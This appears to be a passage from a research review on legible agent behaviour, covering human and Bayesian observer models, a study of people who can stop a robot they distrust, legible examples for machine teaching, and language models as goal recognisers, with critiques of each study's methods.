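The observers in both of these methods are built on Q-values. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) instead based their observer on recorded human moves. They asked 190 online workers to play 30 navigation games each on an eight-by-eight grid, and told them which goal to reach. They then trained a neural network to predict people's moves from their goals. The observer model infers an agent's goal by applying Bayes' rule to these predictions,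 on the assumption that the agent moves as the workers did.

Yu and colleagues trained agents with a bonus for leading this observer to infer the right goal. As printed, the bonus depends on the probability of the action given the goal, so it partly rewards doing what a person with that goal would do, which is closer to predictability than to legibility. They then showed other people the movements of agents trained in different ways and asked them to infer the agents' goals. They conclude that the belief model can help design agents that people find easier to read, which they call "explicable".

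The experiments involved close to 1,000 people in all. In the last one, people played alongside an agent and scored only if both reached matching goals, such as two stars. Neither could tell the other where it was going. Agents that took people's beliefs into account did significantly better than agents that modelled only people's behaviour, and better than agents trained with two established methods. This experiment measures whether people act usefully on what they infer, which guessing from videos can't show. However, an agent can also do well in such a game by predicting how its partner will react, without making its own goal any clearer.

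### People who suspect the robot

People sometimes care less about a robot's goal than about what the robot might do while pursuing it. In *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026) asked 30 people to act as caretakers protecting a valuable item. They told the participants that somebody unknown had deployed a robot there, with unknown intentions, and that the participants could stop it.

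The robot had two ways to reassure them. Both use an imaginary saboteur, an agent rewarded only for breaking the caretaker's rules. In "legible avoidance", the robot chooses the action in each state that would be worth least to the saboteur, as long as the robot's expected reward for its own task stays above a minimum. In "preemptive commitment", the robot goes as soon as possible to a state where it can no longer break the rules, for example by closing the door to the room where the item is.

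Each person watched an optimal robot and one robot of each reassuring kind, in three grid worlds. The table shows average ratings out of 7.

| | Optimal | Preemptive commitment | Legible avoidance | Legible avoidance significantly different from optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot intends damage | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 | Yes |
| Robot hides its intentions | 2.20 | 2.30 | 1.60 | Yes |
| Robot is predictable | 5.03 | 5.00 | 5.57 | Yes |
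| Robot made its goal clear | 5.20 | 5.03 | 5.67 | No |
| Overall trust | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.93 | No |
| People who stopped the robot | 4 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 2 of 30 | Not tested |

Rani and colleagues prove that preemptive commitment reduces mistrust in their model whenever the robot can reach a state of the right kind. But it didn't reduce suspicion among human observers, and twice as many people stopped the robot that committed preemptively as stopped the optimal one. The researchers suggest that people were alarmed because the robot first had to move closer to the valuable item. Their definition averages mistrust over complete trajectories, so it doesn't capture how the robot looks on its way to the door, when a worried caretaker has to decide whether to stop it.

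Legible avoidance made people less suspicious, but it didn't significantly improve their sense of the robot's goal, perhaps because moving away from the valuables shows only what the robot isn't after. The paper's text and table contradict each other on whether people felt better able to predict this robot's next action than the optimal robot's. The table gives a p-value of 1.000, which is impossible with the printed means and standard deviations. The robot was avoiding the valuables in every scene, so the study can't show whether people would still recognise a robot that meant harm.

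### Teaching a machine learner

Legible behaviour might also make better teaching examples. Faria and colleagues tested this by comparing examples of a teacher's actions under a legible policy with examples under an optimal one. The learner was a program that used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the teacher's reward from the examples.

When the examples were unconnected, each showing one action in one state, the learner reached about 80 per cent accuracy after five legible examples or seven optimal ones. When the examples formed complete trajectories, the legible and optimal teachers did not differ significantly.

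The four-cell grid may show why. If a teacher is heading for B, one legible example (going up first) gives an undecided softmax observer a belief in B of 0.81. An optimal teacher with no preference between up and right goes right first half the time, so one optimal example gives the observer an average belief of only 0.58. But if the learner sees the whole trip, the early advantage of going up hardly matters, because a teacher who goes right first then passes through A without stopping, which rules A out.

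The PoLMDP reward also scores each state and action separately, which suits a learner that gets examples one at a time. Faria and colleagues claim in the journal version's abstract that their policies provide better demonstrations for machine teaching, but the tests support this only for unconnected examples. Legible examples could therefore help a teacher who answers questions such as "what would you do here?", but may not help one who demonstrates a whole task.

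The learner was a program, so these results are a form of simulated accuracy. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a way to test human learners, who learn how a robot behaves in two small grid worlds and then predict its actions in new ones. In one world the robot delivers a package, gains reward at recharge stations and loses some in mud. The researchers drew the mud as yellow squares and the stations as green hexagons so that people had to learn from the robot's behaviour, not from what they already knew about mud. They studied self-explanation and erroneous examples, but the same design could compare legible lessons with optimal ones.

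### Language models as observers

An agent's observer may soon often be another AI system. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four language models a formal description of a planning problem, a list of possible goals and some of the actions in an agent's plan. Each model assigned a probability to every goal. The researchers compared the models with a program that counts landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include.

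An answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest probability, alone or tied with others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers across four domains. Each problem had about 14 possible goals on average.

| Share of actions seen | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 67 | 47 | 44 | 3 |
| 30% | 59 | 69 | 37 | 32 | 7 |
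| 50% | 69 | 77 | 45 | 36 | 7 |
| 70% | 87 | 86 | 55 | 38 | 21 |
| 100% | 99 | 97 | 79 | 45 | 25 |

GPT-OSS's early lead is less impressive than it looks because, when given 10 per cent of the actions, it named an average of 4.9 goals as equally likely, while the landmark program named 1.3. GPT-5.4 named 4.6 goals at 10 per cent and 2.0 at 30 per cent, which probably explains why its accuracy fell. Qwen usually named no goal.

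GPT-4o's results matter most for legibility because it did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to models relying on prior assumptions about a domain instead of combining the evidence. A legible agent assumes that an informative action will change what its observer infers, so an observer like GPT-4o would probably gain little from a clearer route.

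The test doesn't measure the effect of legible behaviour directly, because nobody had designed the plans to be legible. The models also saw actions sampled at random from the whole plan, not just from its beginning, so their accuracy when shown 10 per cent of the actions doesn't show how early they could recognise a goal.

### Accidents, longer tasks and unlisted goals

The robot in the PoLMDP study stayed in place when a move failed, so people never had to judge whether a sideways step was intentional. An experiment could show one group a robot that sometimes stalls and another a robot that sometimes veers, and compare how much a legible policy helps each group.

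Results from mazes may not carry over to other tasks, since results can change even between layouts of the same kind of task. In *Through the Clutter*, an in-person study of robot arms, the planners performed significantly differently in cluttered and uncluttered scenes.

Someone who watches ten short videos can give them full attention but has no time to get used to the robot. A colleague who works beside it for months may learn its habits and no longer need the detours it takes to make its goal clear. She will also be busy, so she may miss the one revealing step that a legible plan depends on.

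The list of goals also makes the task easier. If people who didn't recognise the goal picked one of the six at random, about 82 per cent of the answers for the legible robot and 64 per cent for the optimal one came from people who did. More importantly, people who choose from a list can't say that the robot has a goal that isn't on it. In *Can you see how I learn?*, some observers thought that a learning agent had no goal, and others thought that its goal was to learn about its environment, answers that a designer could easily leave off a list.

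Giving observers a list of possible goals can even lead researchers to count a failure as a success. In the earlier example of the overlooked goal, the observer thought that an agent heading for A was heading for C. If a questionnaire had offered her only A and B, she would have chosen A, and the researchers would have counted her answer as correct.
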